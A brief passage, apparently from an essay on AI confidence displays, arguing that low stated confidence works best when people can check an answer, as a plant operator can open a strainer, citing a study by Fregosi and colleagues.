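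Hedging every answer would lead people to discard correct advice along with the errors. Low confidence would do much less harm if it led people to check the answer rather than discard it. Participants in Fregosi and colleagues' study could only keep or change their answer, but a plant operator who reads "clogged strainer, 40%" can open the strainer and look.
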